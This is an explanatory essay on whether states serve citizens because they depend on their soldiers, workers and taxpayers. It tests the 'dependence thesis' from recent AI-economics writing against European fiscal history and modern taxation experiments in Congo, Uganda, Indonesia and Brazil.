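# Do states serve citizens because they need them? The historical evidence on soldiers, workers and taxes

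## The claim that states serve the people they need

The dependence thesis is the claim that states serve people because they depend on them, and to the extent that they do. Dependence means how much a ruler or ruling group would lose if a given population stopped fighting, working or paying taxes. According to the thesis, modern governments came to offer votes, legal protection, schools and pensions because they could not field armies, run industries or raise revenue without ordinary people's cooperation. Historians and political scientists have argued over parts of this claim for decades, usually one at a time. Some study war and taxation, and others study the vote or the welfare state. Since 2025, several writers on artificial intelligence have combined the parts. They expect machines to take over much of the fighting, working and earning, and ask what would then keep governments attentive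 to the people they rule.

The word "serve" covers three things that states have often provided separately. Political rights, above all the right to vote (the franchise), give people a say in who governs. Personal freedoms let them move, speak, own property and choose an employer. Public services include schooling, health care and social insurance. An autocracy can build good clinics while it jails its critics, and British courts protected property long before most British adults could vote. "Responsiveness" can refer to all three, but a study that traces one of them to the state's dependence on its people doesn't explain the others.

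### Who makes the claim

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) gives the fullest statement of this claim, as part of a broader argument about how humanity could lose influence step by step, without a sudden machine takeover. The paper argues that the apparent fit between governments and human interests is "a byproduct of their dependence on human participation and support". States depend on citizens to serve as soldiers, to work in the economy and the administration, and to pay taxes. In its account, a state that competes economically invests in schools because it needs an educated workforce, and a state that draws its army from the general population extends political rights because it needs motivated soldiers. On taxes, the paper points to rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and can be more independent of their citizens.

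Kulveit and colleagues add that governments collect taxes and keep order mostly through willing compliance, meaning the service, work or payment that people give because they accept the terms. They suspect that the need for this compliance restrains states more than elections do. States also need compliance from the people who work for them, since officials have some discretion in applying the law, soldiers and police can refuse orders, and even a totalitarian ruler needs people to staff the security services.

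The paper covers this history in a few paragraphs and relies on citations without testing any of it. For the general link between states' reliance on their people and more inclusive institutions, it cites Charles Tilly's *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990). For willing compliance it cites Margaret Levi's *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988) and a 2009 article by Levi and Audrey Sacks, and for oil states a 1987 volume by Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani. Two other citations seem to fit poorly with the claim they support, that mass schooling and broad political participation were responses to dependence. Agustina Paglayan's article, judging by its title, is about the "violent origins" of public school systems and whether they offered education or indoctrination. The other, by Babajide and colleagues, is about violent conflict and state capacity in sub-Saharan Africa. The paper's examples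 are South Korea and Taiwan, where autocracies invested in education and the rule of law and became democracies about two generations later. Both cases fit the thesis, but a fair test would also have to include China, which has schooled its workforce for as long and remains a one-party state.

In their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (April 2025), Drago and Laine argue that powerful actors care about ordinary people for two reasons. People offer a return on investment, usually through taxes or profits, and they affect the actor's hold on power, through votes or credible threats. A government that taxes a varied economy collects more when its citizens produce more, so it has reason to fund schools and roads, run reliable courts and protect the flow of information. Drago and Laine support the argument about taxes with work on resource-rich countries, including Terry Lynn Karl's *The Paradox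 of Plenty*, Miguel Centeno's study of war and taxation in nineteenth-century Latin America, several papers by Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson, and an article by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on why some oil-rich states are generous to their people.

For long-run history, the social contract chapter of *The Intelligence Curse* cites Ian Morris's *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, which argues that social structures and values change with a society's technology. It also cites *Anarchy as Architect* by MacInnes and colleagues, which argues that states must adopt whatever internal structure lets them survive against other states. One of its ancient examples is the move from bronze weapons, which were so scarce that only a small elite carried them, to iron weapons, which could equip a mass infantry.

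Drago and Laine are also more open than most about rival explanations. They give three reasons why states have come to care more about people over the past few centuries. The first is the moral and political change that followed the Enlightenment. The second is wealth and technology, since most pre-industrial societies were too poor to do much for the poor, and many medicines did not yet exist. The third is incentives, which they call underappreciated. They do not say how much of the change each reason explains, and one would need to know that to predict what happens when only the incentives change.

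The most quoted version of this claim is a remark by David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of the Kulveit paper. In an interview recorded in August 2025 with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a long-running podcast, he said that Western states had treated people well for the last two or three hundred years "because they've needed us". He added, in a part of the sentence that is repeated less often, that freedom, private property and self-determination had been "the most effective recipe for growth". The programme's written summary presents this as a claim about rivalry between countries, in which nations that educated and empowered their citizens built better armies and more productive economies.

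Others have taken up the idea. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho 2025), an Oxford economics paper from the same month as *Gradual Disempowerment*, describes a "mutual dependency" between capital and labor that has held throughout history and that AI could break. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that democracy ultimately depends on the economy's need for the population as a whole. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the thesis as a premise for tax policy. This repetition adds little evidence, because the tax paper takes the claim from Kulveit and colleagues, and Amodei says only that others have written about it and that he agrees.

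These versions share a slogan but differ in how need is supposed to work. In some passages people bargain. They can withhold something the ruler needs, so the ruler makes concessions to keep them from doing so. In others the state invests in people because a healthy, schooled and free population produces more, whether or not anyone threatens to stop work. Drago and Laine's Silicon Valley example describes bargaining, since firms offer a laundry service because engineers could leave, not because it multiplies revenue. Paying for an engineer's training would be investment. Duvenaud's full sentence describes investment, and it explains property rights and free movement much better than the vote, which a ruler who wanted growth could withhold. The version in the podcast summary doesn't require a calculating ruler, since states that failed to cultivate their people would lose to those that did.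 That could explain gradual change across many countries, but hardly why a particular parliament passed a particular reform.

### Needing people and fearing them

Drago and Laine's second reason, the effect people have on a ruler's hold on power, combines the influence of voters with the threat of revolt. Voters matter to politicians once they have the vote, but that cannot explain how they got it. A credible threat of revolt can, even if the ruler does not depend on them in the sense used here. A rough way to tell need from fear is to imagine that the group vanished overnight. The ruler needed the group if its loss would leave the ruler worse off, and feared it if its loss would be a relief.

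Many groups were both necessary to the state and dangerous to it. A strike withdraws labor that employers and the treasury need, and it also brings a crowd into the street. Conscripts defend the ruler, but they also learn to use weapons. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish the two, at least in principle, by treating the danger of an uprising or coup as a further check, in addition to dependence. Carvalho appeals to both without weighing them. The paper describes mutual dependency, but it also says that the advanced economies built welfare states to stave off socialist revolution.

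A state's need for its people should be separated from its fear of them, because different evidence bears on each and each would end under different conditions. A government could stop needing workers and still fear the unemployed. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) reviewed the literature on why democracy arose and treated fear of revolt, mass armies and the demand for educated workers as separate causes. He judged fear unlikely to have been the driving force, mainly because countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. This is weak evidence, because private gun ownership is a poor measure of how frightened a government is, and because he excluded revolutions by limiting the review to transitions that leaders started or helped along. He also reports Acemoglu and Robinson's view that elites in Britain, France, Sweden and Germany widened the franchise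 to prevent unrest, which supports fear as a cause. A 2026 forum post, *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, is more cautious. It lists strikes, taxation and sacrifice in war as ways citizens could make "non-cooperation costly", but acknowledges that there is no single accepted theory of which of them caused democracy.

### A simple decision rule

A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates what must be true for the thesis to hold.

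Suppose a population can make a contribution worth V to a ruler, who has three options. The ruler can concede, granting rights or services at a cost c and receiving a share p1 of the contribution. The ruler can coerce, spending k on overseers, police and punishment and receiving a share p0. Or the ruler can neglect the population, spending nothing and receiving nothing. Conceding is worth p1 × V − c and coercing is worth p0 × V − k, so conceding beats coercing when

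(p1 − p0) × V > c − k.

The left side is the extra contribution that willing people give, and the right side is the extra cost of winning them over. Let p1 be 0.9, c be 25 and k be 10.

| Case | Concede | Coerce | Neglect | Best for the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V = 100, p0 = 0.6 | 65 | 50 | 0 | Concede |
| V = 100, p0 = 0.85 | 65 | 75 | 0 | Coerce |
| V = 10, p0 = 0.6 | −16 | −4 | 0 | Neglect |

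The ruler depends on the population equally in the first two rows but treats it in opposite ways, because the amount that force alone can extract differs. An overseer can count sacks of grain and punish a shortfall, which keeps p0 high. It is much harder to force a clerk to use good judgment or a soldier far from any officer to show initiative. Dependence makes the ruler's decision more consequential, but it doesn't determine whether the ruler serves people or coerces them.

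With p0 at 0.6, the ruler concedes as long as V is above 50, coerces when V is between about 17 and 50, and neglects the population when V is lower. If a population's contribution fell from 100 to 40, the ruler would therefore turn to force, and would neglect the population only if its contribution fell further. With p0 at 0.85, the ruler would concede only if V were above 300.

States can also become more responsive without becoming more dependent on their people. If growing wealth or better medicine cut the cost of concessions from 25 to 5, conceding in the second row would be worth 85, which is more than coercion. This is Drago and Laine's affluence explanation in the same terms. Fear of revolt can also make concessions worthwhile. Suppose V is zero and refusing a demand leaves a one-in-twenty chance of a revolt that would cost the ruler 1,000. The expected loss is 50, so a concession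 that costs 25 and removes the danger is worthwhile, unless the police can remove it for 10.

The rule leaves out a great deal. In it, the ruler is one person making one choice, and a concession is as easy to withdraw as to grant.

### What would support the thesis, and what would count against it

If the thesis is right, a state should serve its citizens better after it comes to depend on them more, and the people it newly needs should gain the most. Young men who face the draft should gain more than men of the same class who do not. The gains should shrink, or at least stop growing, when the need passes. The evidence would be stronger if ministers and legislators at the time gave need as their reason, though politicians also say such things to justify what they wanted anyway.

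The claim would be less plausible if groups the state did not need won rights at the same time as groups it did. It would also be less plausible if countries with very different armies and economies adopted the same reform within a few years of each other, which would suggest imitation or shared ideas, or if rights lasted long after the state stopped needing the people who held them. *Is progress inevitable*, another forum post, argues that rights do last, since a group is very hard to exclude once institutions include it and there are basically no examples of countries turning less liberal after finding great natural wealth.

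Populations that rulers needed badly and still coerced harshly are harder to classify. They contradict both the thesis as its proponents usually word it and Duvenaud's companion remark that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". A defender can reply that coercion was easy in those cases, as in the second row of the table. This reply is fair only if someone can measure how hard coercion was, and how much it yielded, without looking at the outcome first. Otherwise a defender can make the thesis fit every case by assuming that coercion was hard wherever people gained rights and easy wherever they were held in bondage.

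Timing alone settles little. Von Knebel makes the point about national income and democracy, which tend to rise together while leaving it unclear which drives which, and the same doubt hangs over wars and voting laws. Researchers have a few standard ways to get closer to a cause:

- Comparing a country with itself over time removes the influence of anything that stays fixed, such as its geography, though not of other things that changed in the same years.
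- A natural experiment uses an event that divided similar people or places more or less by chance, as a draft lottery does, so that later differences between them probably come from the event.
- An instrumental variable is an outside factor that shifts the supposed cause and can affect the outcome only through it, which lets researchers set aside the rest of the variation; the weak point is usually the word "only".
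- A placebo test looks for the effect where it should not exist, for example in the years before a tax began or among men too old for the draft, and finding it there suggests that something else produced the main result.

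## War, taxes and the rise of parliaments in Europe

The longest-studied version of the dependence thesis is about money. Medieval European kings lived mainly on rents from their own lands, customs duties and payments their tenants owed them. This income rarely covered the cost of a war, so they asked their subjects for taxes, and many historians and political scientists trace Europe's parliaments to those requests. The argument covers political rights and the security of property, but it has little bearing on public services, because these governments provided very few.

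One explanation for the rise of parliaments is that rulers had to bargain for the money to fight wars. Between about 1400 and 1800, cannon, new kinds of fortress, permanent navies and much larger armies made war far more expensive, and a ruler who fell behind could lose territory or the throne. Most of the wealth that could pay for an army belonged to nobles, towns and the church. They could hide it, move it or refuse to hand it over, and the ruler had few officials to collect it, so asking was easier than seizing. The ruler called an assembly, and its members agreed to a tax. In return they wanted old grievances settled, a promise of no new taxes without their consent and, later, the chance to inspect the accounts. Each war brought another request, until the meetings became a regular part of government.

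In *The Sinews of Power* (1989), the historian John Brewer called eighteenth-century Britain a fiscal-military state, meaning one whose taxes, debts and administration existed mainly to pay for war. About four-fifths of the government's spending went on the armed forces and on debts from earlier wars.

### Tilly's paths to the modern state

The American sociologist Charles Tilly set out the best-known theory of this kind in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), which sought to explain why national states replaced Europe's empires, city-states and leagues. He argued that rulers prepared for war with the resources their regions offered. In regions with few towns and little cash, such as Russia and Brandenburg, they took men and produce directly from the countryside with the landlords' help, and built large administrations to manage this. In regions full of merchants, such as Genoa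 and the Dutch Republic, they hired soldiers with loans and taxes on trade, and the merchants kept a strong influence over government. England and France combined the two methods, and Tilly thought the combination prevailed because it could support large armies from the state's own people and economy.

Parliaments are a side issue in that book, but it contains the bargaining argument. Tilly describes English kings who never wanted a parliament but conceded power to barons, and then to clergy, gentry and townsmen, while persuading them to pay for wars. Boucoyannis quotes this passage in *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation* (2015) in order to dispute it.

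Tilly treats the political side more fully in *The Emergence of Citizenship in France and Elsewhere* (1995). He argues that from about 1750, armies outgrew the supply of mercenaries worth hiring, so rulers turned to their own populations for troops and for the taxes to pay them. People resisted in ways ranging from foot-dragging to rebellion, and officials responded with a mixture of repression, persuasion and bargaining. These dealings produced citizenship, which he defines as enforceable rights and obligations between a state and its members. In Tilly's account, consultation that binds a government requires extensive taxation at home, representation in setting and collecting those taxes, and civilian control of the army.

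The 1990 book supports only part of the claim for which Kulveit and colleagues cite it. Taxes and soldiers are central to Tilly's account, but labor hardly figures in it. Resistance matters as much as need, a point Tilly had already made in a 1985 essay, in which popular resistance to exploitation forces rulers to accept limits on themselves. On his coercive path, the same need for men and money left peasants worse off. The 1995 article would have been a better citation, although Tilly cautions there that Mussolini, Hitler, Franco and Salazar all stressed the bonds of citizenship too.

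### Why some taxpayers had more to bargain with

Robert Bates and Da-Hsiang Donald Lien argued in a 1985 article that the owners of mobile wealth had the most bargaining power with rulers. Unlike landowners, they could move or hide their wealth, so a ruler who wanted to tax it had to offer them some influence over policy.

An example with invented numbers shows the logic. Suppose a ruler taxes 100 units of wealth at a rate t, and a fraction e × t of the wealth vanishes from the collectors' sight. Revenue is then

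100 × t × (1 − e × t),

which peaks when t = 1/(2e). For land, let e be 1. The best rate is 50 percent, and it brings in 25. For merchants' cash, let e be 4. The best rate is only 12.5 percent and brings in 6.25. Now suppose that an assembly lets the merchants watch how the ruler spends the money, and that they respond by hiding half as much at any given rate. With e at 2, the best rate is 25 percent and revenue doubles to 12.5. The assembly is worth having if it costs the ruler less than 6.25. The landowners, who had nowhere to hide their fields, get no such offer.

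Margaret Levi's *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988) explains why an assembly might change the merchants' behaviour. Levi calls tax compliance "quasi-voluntary" because taxpayers choose to pay but face punishment if they are caught not paying. They pay more readily when they trust the ruler to keep the bargain and expect their neighbours to pay too, and a representative body can help with both. In her account, English kings had a weaker bargaining position than French kings and so conceded more, yet the resulting Parliament increased the Crown's capacity to tax, which she calls a paradox. Boucoyannis objects that "quasi-voluntary" describes modern taxpayers better than medieval ones. Medieval taxes relied more on compulsion and usually paid for the king's own wars, often in defence of his family's distant lands.

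This kind of bargaining power lasts only while the ruler has no better source of funds. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, mention that medieval states usually honoured their debts, but that several major defaults came when a second lender with more to lend appeared. Their first example is Edward I of England, who confiscated the wealth of the country's Jews once Italian merchants had begun to lend on a larger scale. According to Boucoyannis, the wealth of English Jews equalled about a third of the coin in circulation in the 1240s, but the Crown had taxed away more than half of their capital by 1258, and by 1290 they were poor. When Parliament asked Edward to expel them that year, in return for the largest tax of his reign, he lost almost no revenue by agreeing. Antisemitism and social pressures led other rulers to expel Jews without any parliament asking, so their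 lost usefulness was probably not the motive, but it removed a reason to refuse.

### England after 1688

The most famous bargain between a government and people with money followed the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament's leaders and a Dutch invasion replaced James II with William III. Until then, English kings had been unreliable borrowers. North and Weingast put the Crown's revenue in 1617 at £450,000 and its spending at £486,000. The Crown covered such gaps by selling land and demanding loans under threat. That year James I borrowed nearly £100,000 in London for twelve months at 10 percent. He paid the first year's interest and then stopped, and the lenders waited until 1628 for the principal. In 1672 Charles II suspended payment on more than £1 million.

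After 1688 the Crown needed Parliament's assent to change the terms of a loan or a tax, and it could no longer dismiss judges who displeased it. Parliament began to attach a particular tax to each long-term loan, to cover the interest. In 1694 it let the subscribers to one large loan form the Bank of England, which could not lend to the Crown without Parliament's consent. North and Weingast argue that these rules made the government's promises believable, because the people who would lose from a default could now veto it. They present the growth of borrowing as evidence:

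| Year | Government spending | Government debt | Interest on borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1688 | £1.8 million | £1.0 million | 6 to 30% (short-term loans only) |
| 1697 | £7.9 million | £16.7 million | 6.3% |
| 1720 | £6.0 million | £54.0 million | 5% (loan of 1721) |
| 1740 | £6.2 million | £47.4 million | 3% (loan of 1739) |

England's first long-term loans, in 1693 and 1694, cost as much as 14 percent in interest. Tax revenue also rose, by Brewer's figures, to about £3.6 million a year during the war of 1689 to 1697, roughly double the level before the 1688 revolution, and to about £12 million a year during the American war.

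North and Weingast give two reasons why William and his successors kept to the settlement. Parliament had just removed one king and could remove another, and it voted enough money for a major war against France. Fear of removal therefore helped keep monarchs to the settlement even in the leading case for the power of the purse.

The interest rates are weaker evidence than they look. Sussman and Yafeh (2002), in *Constitutions and commitment*, found that British rates stayed fairly high for much of the eighteenth century, fluctuated with political instability and moved together with Dutch rates, which suggests that conditions in the wider capital market affected them. In a later version of the paper, they report that the extra interest lenders demanded for the risk of British debt even rose in the decades after 1688. Their claim that the volume of debt stayed low for nearly a century is harder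 to accept, because North and Weingast estimate that by 1720 the debt was about as large as a year's national output. Stasavage, a political scientist, found that the state's credit was better when the Whigs, who had closer ties to its creditors, controlled the two houses of Parliament. If so, lenders' safety depended on their allies holding a majority, which is narrower protection than a constitution.

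In *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (2012), Cox reviews critics who think the important reforms came gradually before 1688, and defends the revolution's importance by pointing to different reforms. This dispute matters less for the dependence thesis than for economic history, because all sides describe concessions to people who had money to lend.

### The same wars with other results

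Prussia and Russia fought expensive wars and needed revenue but did not have strong parliaments, so these pressures were not enough to produce them. The German historian Otto Hintze argued in the early 1900s that war on land had pushed states away from parliamentary rule. Britain could rely on the sea and a navy for defense, while Prussia had long open borders and kept a large standing army, which its rulers could also use at home.

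Prussia's ruler did bargain with the nobles over taxes. In 1653 Frederick William, the Elector of Brandenburg, asked the assembly of his core territory for money to maintain an army. The nobles granted 530,000 thalers over six years, and he confirmed their authority over the peasants on their estates. The full assembly never met again. When the next war came, he collected taxes without consent and used soldiers to enforce collection. By 1740 his successors had an army of about 80,000 in a country of little more than two million people. In Russia, the law code of 1649 bound peasants to the land. Peter the Great conscripted them for life from 1705, and in the 1720s he imposed a head tax on every male peasant to support the army. Both states depended heavily on their rural population, but their rulers found it easier to coerce peasants than to make concessions to them.

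Brian Downing's *The Military Revolution and Political Change* (1992) argues that much of medieval Europe had assemblies and local self-government, and that these survived best where rulers could fight without placing heavy demands on their own people. The sea protected England, which stayed out of most continental wars, the Dutch had commercial wealth and allies, and Sweden lived partly off the lands its armies occupied. Where a ruler had to raise a modern army from a poor country, the assemblies were an obstacle and he broke their power. On this view, heavy dependence on the population destroyed representation, which counts against the dependence thesis. The argument works best for the century before 1688, since Britain afterwards taxed its people very heavily and kept its Parliament.

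Thomas Ertman's *Birth of the Leviathan* (1997) puts more weight on how the assemblies had formed. English members of Parliament came from counties and towns that already ran their own affairs, so they could act together. In the German lands and France, nobles, clergy and towns met as separate orders, each with its own privileges, and a ruler could buy off one at the expense of another, as in the 1653 deal in Brandenburg.

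The contrast between parliaments and absolute rule is less sharp than it seems. *Power over the Most Powerful* notes that a long line of historical research has found that "absolutist" kings had less control over their societies than the word implies. Poland also complicates the contrast, because its nobles had one of the strongest assemblies in Europe and used it to keep taxes low and the army small. By 1795, its neighbours had divided up the whole country. A parliament that kept the state short of money was thus unlikely to last, so anyone who looks only at the states that survived will find parliaments and high revenue together.

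Outside Europe, the first steps of the argument often failed. Miguel Centeno, whose work Drago and Laine cite, found that the wars of nineteenth-century Latin America did more to create debt than to build states. Governments paid for them with foreign loans, customs duties and newly printed money. They lacked the officials to tax the wealthy and had little support from the wealthy for doing so. This record fits the dependence thesis, since rulers who did not rely on their people's taxes had no reason to concede anything. It also fits the rival view that a state must already be able to collect taxes before any bargain over them can matter.

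### Whether kings bargained or gave orders

Boucoyannis applies that rival view to England itself. She argues that attending the English Parliament began as a duty. Magnates who held land from the king had to come when he summoned them, and faced penalties if they stayed away without his permission. He also ordered counties and towns to send representatives with full legal authority to bind the people who had sent them, so that nobody could later reject a tax by saying they had not agreed to it. The communities bore the cost, which for a knight could be double the daily wage for military service. Few representatives served twice in the early period. It took until the early 1400s for people to want the seats enough that Parliament passed laws against outsiders taking them.

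The timing is also evidence against a simple bargain. Two of the 63 articles of Magna Carta, which the barons forced on King John in 1215, concerned taxation, and later reissues left both out. By 1400 Parliament had asked kings some forty times to reconfirm the charter, usually when the kings wanted money. Boucoyannis reads this as a trade of taxes for promises that kings kept breaking. Representatives of the counties and towns attended only six of the fifty parliaments held between 1258 and 1286, and did not attend every parliament until 1327.

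France is her main counterexample, because French assemblies bargained much harder. In 1355 the Estates offered to pay for the kingdom's defence if the king gave them a part in government, regular meetings and control over collecting and spending the tax. The deal collapsed when the nobles refused to pay. French assemblies sometimes won refunds when a threatened war never came. Yet after 1614 the Estates-General did not meet again until 1789. England could also match French military spending in the 1290s with less than a fifth of France's population.

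*Kings as Judges* (2021) links the difference between the English Parliament and the French Estates-General to the nobility. English nobles paid relatively heavy taxes and so had a reason to attend Parliament, where the king set them, whereas the Estates-General declined as French nobles secured their exemptions. The book argues that taxes were still too irregular to sustain a parliament by themselves, and that powerful people returned between wars to seek justice, since they could also submit petitions in Parliament.

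In the bargaining account, the ruler is short of money, so people can demand something in return for consenting to taxes. In Boucoyannis's account, the ruler can already take the money, and people organise because they can't escape taxation. Present-day experiments can test whether taxation has that effect now. Her account leaves open where the English Crown's early strength came from, beyond the king's position as ultimate landlord. She accepts that bargaining mattered later, once Parliament existed, so the seventeenth century is less of a problem for the dependence thesis than the thirteenth.

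In *The Decline and Rise of Democracy* (2020), Stasavage argues that a king who doesn't know what a district produces, and has no officials to find out, will set the tax too high or too low, so he consults people who do know and who can collect it for him. European kings were in this position after the fall of Rome. Chinese emperors, who had a trained bureaucracy, could more often do without such councils. This account can be reconciled with Boucoyannis's because Stasavage compares Europe with China and the Islamic world, while Boucoyannis compares England with its neighbours. Most European rulers may have needed local notables, while only a few could make them attend. *Kings as Judges* reports that the English Crown conscripted its subjects to do judicial work that paid officials did in France, which fits both accounts.

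Stasavage's version also implies that rulers can stop depending on their subjects even if what people produce stays the same. Rulers who acquire better records, surveys and officials have less reason to consult their subjects.

### Who the bargains left out

North and Weingast write that Parliament "represented wealth holders". At the start of the eighteenth century perhaps one person in twenty in England could vote, all of them men. Many more people paid taxes. The loans North and Weingast list were backed largely by excises, import duties and charges on coal, which people without a vote paid whenever they bought beer or fuel. Landowners also paid a separate land tax, but as the century went on the duties on everyday goods supplied most of the revenue, and much of it went to the state's creditors as interest.

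The British government badly needed the money from taxes on drink and imported goods, but the consumers who ultimately paid them got no vote in return. Consumers had little bargaining power because the government collected the taxes from brewers and importers and didn't need the consumers' cooperation. They could still make trouble. In 1733 Robert Walpole, the king's chief minister, dropped a plan to extend the excise to wine and tobacco after merchants petitioned and crowds filled the streets, though of the two groups only the merchants had friends in Parliament.

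Britain's reform of 1832 gave the vote to roughly one man in five. Britain did not extend it to nearly all men until 1918, more than six centuries after the parliament of 1295, and women got it on equal terms ten years later. French men gained the vote permanently in 1848 and French women in 1944. In Prussia, where nobles had secured the obedience of their peasants in 1653, peasants remained in hereditary subjection until the reforms of the early nineteenth century. The Prussian voting system weighted ballots by tax payments until 1918. By the time these countries gave most adults a vote, their governments were drafting mass armies and wanted military service from poor men as well as taxes on goods such as beer.

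## Whether taxing people makes governments answer to them today

Many poor countries have only recently begun to tax most of their people directly, so researchers can watch a process that historians of medieval Europe have to reconstruct from charters and accounts. The claim they test has two steps. People who pay tax, or expect to, may watch the government more closely and ask more of it. A government that needs their tax may then give them more. Either step can happen without the other. Officials can ignore complaints or arrest the people who make them, and a government can repair roads to encourage payment before anyone has complained. Most experiments measure what citizens do, and there is much less evidence on what governments do in return.

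### Comparisons between countries

Ross (2004), in *Does Taxation Lead to Representation?*, tested two versions of the idea. If people resent taxes themselves, a government that takes a larger share of national income should face more pressure to democratise. If they judge taxes by the services they get in return, the pressure should rise when taxes go up and services do not. Using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, Ross found that higher taxes relative to government services tended to make states more democratic, while higher taxes relative to income did not.

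Ross's result implies that a government that taxes and spends 20 percent of national income is more likely to democratise than one that taxes 20 percent but spends 35 percent, with oil or foreign aid supplying the rest. The result concerns taxes relative to services, so it supports a narrower claim than "taxation brings representation". It also leaves the cause uncertain, because the ratio of taxes to services rises when a government in financial trouble cuts spending, and autocrats who run out of money can fall for reasons unrelated to tax.

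Poor data on government revenue held back this research for years, and many scholars used a country's income from oil and minerals as a stand-in. In *Taxation, non-tax revenue and democracy*, Prichard, Salardi and Segal (2018) reran the strongest existing tests on a new dataset of government revenue. They found a large link between non-tax revenue and autocracy, which they attribute to the makeup of government revenue rather than to resource income in general. That fits the dependence thesis, in which the ruler's own sources of money matter. It fits equally well with the explanation that a ruler with an independent income can buy supporters and pay more police.

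Both studies measure an outcome, how democratic a country is, without showing whether taxpayers demanded it.

### A first tax in Kananga

The best test of the demand step comes from Kananga, a city of about a million people in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In 2015 the national government split the country's provinces, and the provincial government based in Kananga lost its diamond-mining territory and, according to its finance minister, 40 percent of its revenue. It turned to a property tax that it had never tried to collect from ordinary households. Most owners owed about two dollars a year, roughly a day's income for the median household.

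For *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, Weigel (2020) worked with the government to turn the campaign into an experiment. A lottery picked 253 of the city's 431 neighbourhoods for the first round, in 2016. Collectors there went from door to door, wrote a taxpayer number on each house and asked owners to pay the tax. The other neighbourhoods were scheduled for 2017. The analysis covers only 356 neighbourhoods, because there was violence in one part of the city and a few areas had no homes. Where collectors went, 11.6 percent of owners paid, compared with 0.1 percent elsewhere.

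Congo had cancelled its elections, so Weigel could not use voting to measure political demands. Instead, surveyors invited people to meetings with the finance minister and gave them anonymous forms for evaluating the government, which they had to take to a box in the city centre.

| What people did | Untaxed neighbourhoods | Increase in taxed neighbourhoods |
|---|---|---|
| Attended a meeting | 17% | 4.5 points |
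| Submitted an evaluation | 9.9% | 2.4 points |
| Did either | 16% | 5.0 points |
| Did both | 3.5% | 2.7 points |

The figure for either activity is lower than the one for meetings alone because the government stopped holding meetings in April 2017, so people surveyed later could only submit a form. Taking part cost the average participant about a day's household income in motorcycle-taxi fares and lost time. The effect showed no sign of fading between roughly four and thirteen months after the tax visit.

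Many participants spoke as if they were bargaining. "Erosion threatens our neighborhoods, and the government does nothing," one said, "so why should we pay?" About a third of the comments at the meetings tied taxes directly to better government. Weigel concludes that bargaining explains the results best, and notes that 86 percent of the participants from taxed neighbourhoods had not paid. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because about 88 percent of all owners there had not paid. People who had already paid took part about as often as registered neighbours who had not, although they could no longer withhold that year's tax.

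Having a number on the wall was the factor that did correlate with participation. Participants in taxed neighbourhoods were also more likely than non-participants there to expect the government to punish people who refused to pay. These findings resemble Boucoyannis's account of medieval England, in which people organise because they can't escape taxation, though Weigel warns against using his results to interpret European history.

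Weigel did not measure whether the provincial government responded, explaining that it provides roads and drains to areas larger than a neighbourhood and that budgets take years to change. The meetings don't count as a concession to taxpayers, since people from untaxed neighbourhoods were also invited. The campaign also gave citizens little leverage. Property tax supplied just under 5 percent of the province's revenue afterwards, so the government would have lost little even if everyone had refused to pay.

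Ahrenshop, Bergeron and colleagues (2023), in *Delegating Tax Collection Does Not Adversely Affect Demand for Accountability*, followed up in the same city. A lottery decided whether state agents or local chiefs collected the tax in each of 101 neighbourhoods, and 2,631 residents could then request an audit of an antipoverty programme run jointly by the government and the chiefs. The researchers found no evidence that the choice of collector affected these requests. Because someone collected tax in every neighbourhood, the experiment can't show whether taxation itself led residents to request audits.

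### Whether people guard tax money more closely

Other experiments compare tax revenue with windfalls such as oil money and foreign aid. For *Keeping the Public Purse*, Paler (2013) ran a public awareness campaign with nearly 1,900 people in Blora, a district on the Indonesian island of Java. The campaign led some to think of the district's budget as tax money and others to think of it as a windfall. Those who thought about taxes were more willing to monitor the district government and to act against its leaders, for instance by sending in a postcard. In 2022 Loomas and colleagues reran the analysis with Paler's own data and code and reproduced seven of eight claims. This checked the calculations, but testing whether Indonesians elsewhere would react the same way would require new participants.

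Lucy Martin offers an explanation for such results in *Taxation, Loss Aversion, and Accountability* (2014). People generally feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, and a tax takes away money they already thought of as theirs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one citizen earns 10 and pays 4 in tax, while another receives 6 and foreign aid puts 4 into the public fund. A corrupt leader steals the fund, so both citizens end up with 6. A public service worth 4 would have made up for the taxpayer's loss, but it would have been a gain for the other citizen. If losses weigh twice as much as gains, the theft feels like a loss of 8 to the taxpayer and 4 to the other citizen, so the taxpayer will go to more trouble to punish the leader.

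In laboratory games in Uganda, Martin found that taxation raised people's willingness to punish leaders by 12 percent overall, and by 30 percent in the group with the most experience of paying taxes. Participants played only once, so punishing a leader could not secure better treatment in a later round. This suggests that they were driven more by anger at the loss than by calculation.

*Accountability and taxation* (Sjursen, 2018) separates two differences between taxes and windfalls. People earn the money that a government taxes, and they usually hold it before handing it over. In the experiment, taxation increased the demand for accountability when people had both earned the money and held it first.

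In a larger comparison published in 2019, however, Brandon de la Cuesta, Helen Milner, Daniel Nielson and Steve Knack reported that people in Ghana and Uganda demanded as much accountability over oil and aid money as over taxes. People may feel that they own their country's oil too, especially if a campaign has told them so. The result weakens any general claim that untaxed citizens don't care how governments spend money. It does not contradict the Kananga findings, which concern how people respond to the arrival of a tax collector rather than to a description of the budget.

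All of these experiments measured citizens' demands, and none measured a real government's response.

### What governments do when they need tax

Evidence on how governments respond to taxing people comes mainly from local government in Latin America, where neighbouring towns often have the same powers but different sources of money. Lucie Gadenne's *Tax Me, But Spend Wisely?* (2017) studied a Brazilian programme that helped municipalities modernise their tax offices. Municipalities that collected more tax as a result built more and better school facilities. Gadenne found no such improvement in municipalities that received larger federal grants because their population had crossed a threshold in the grant formula.

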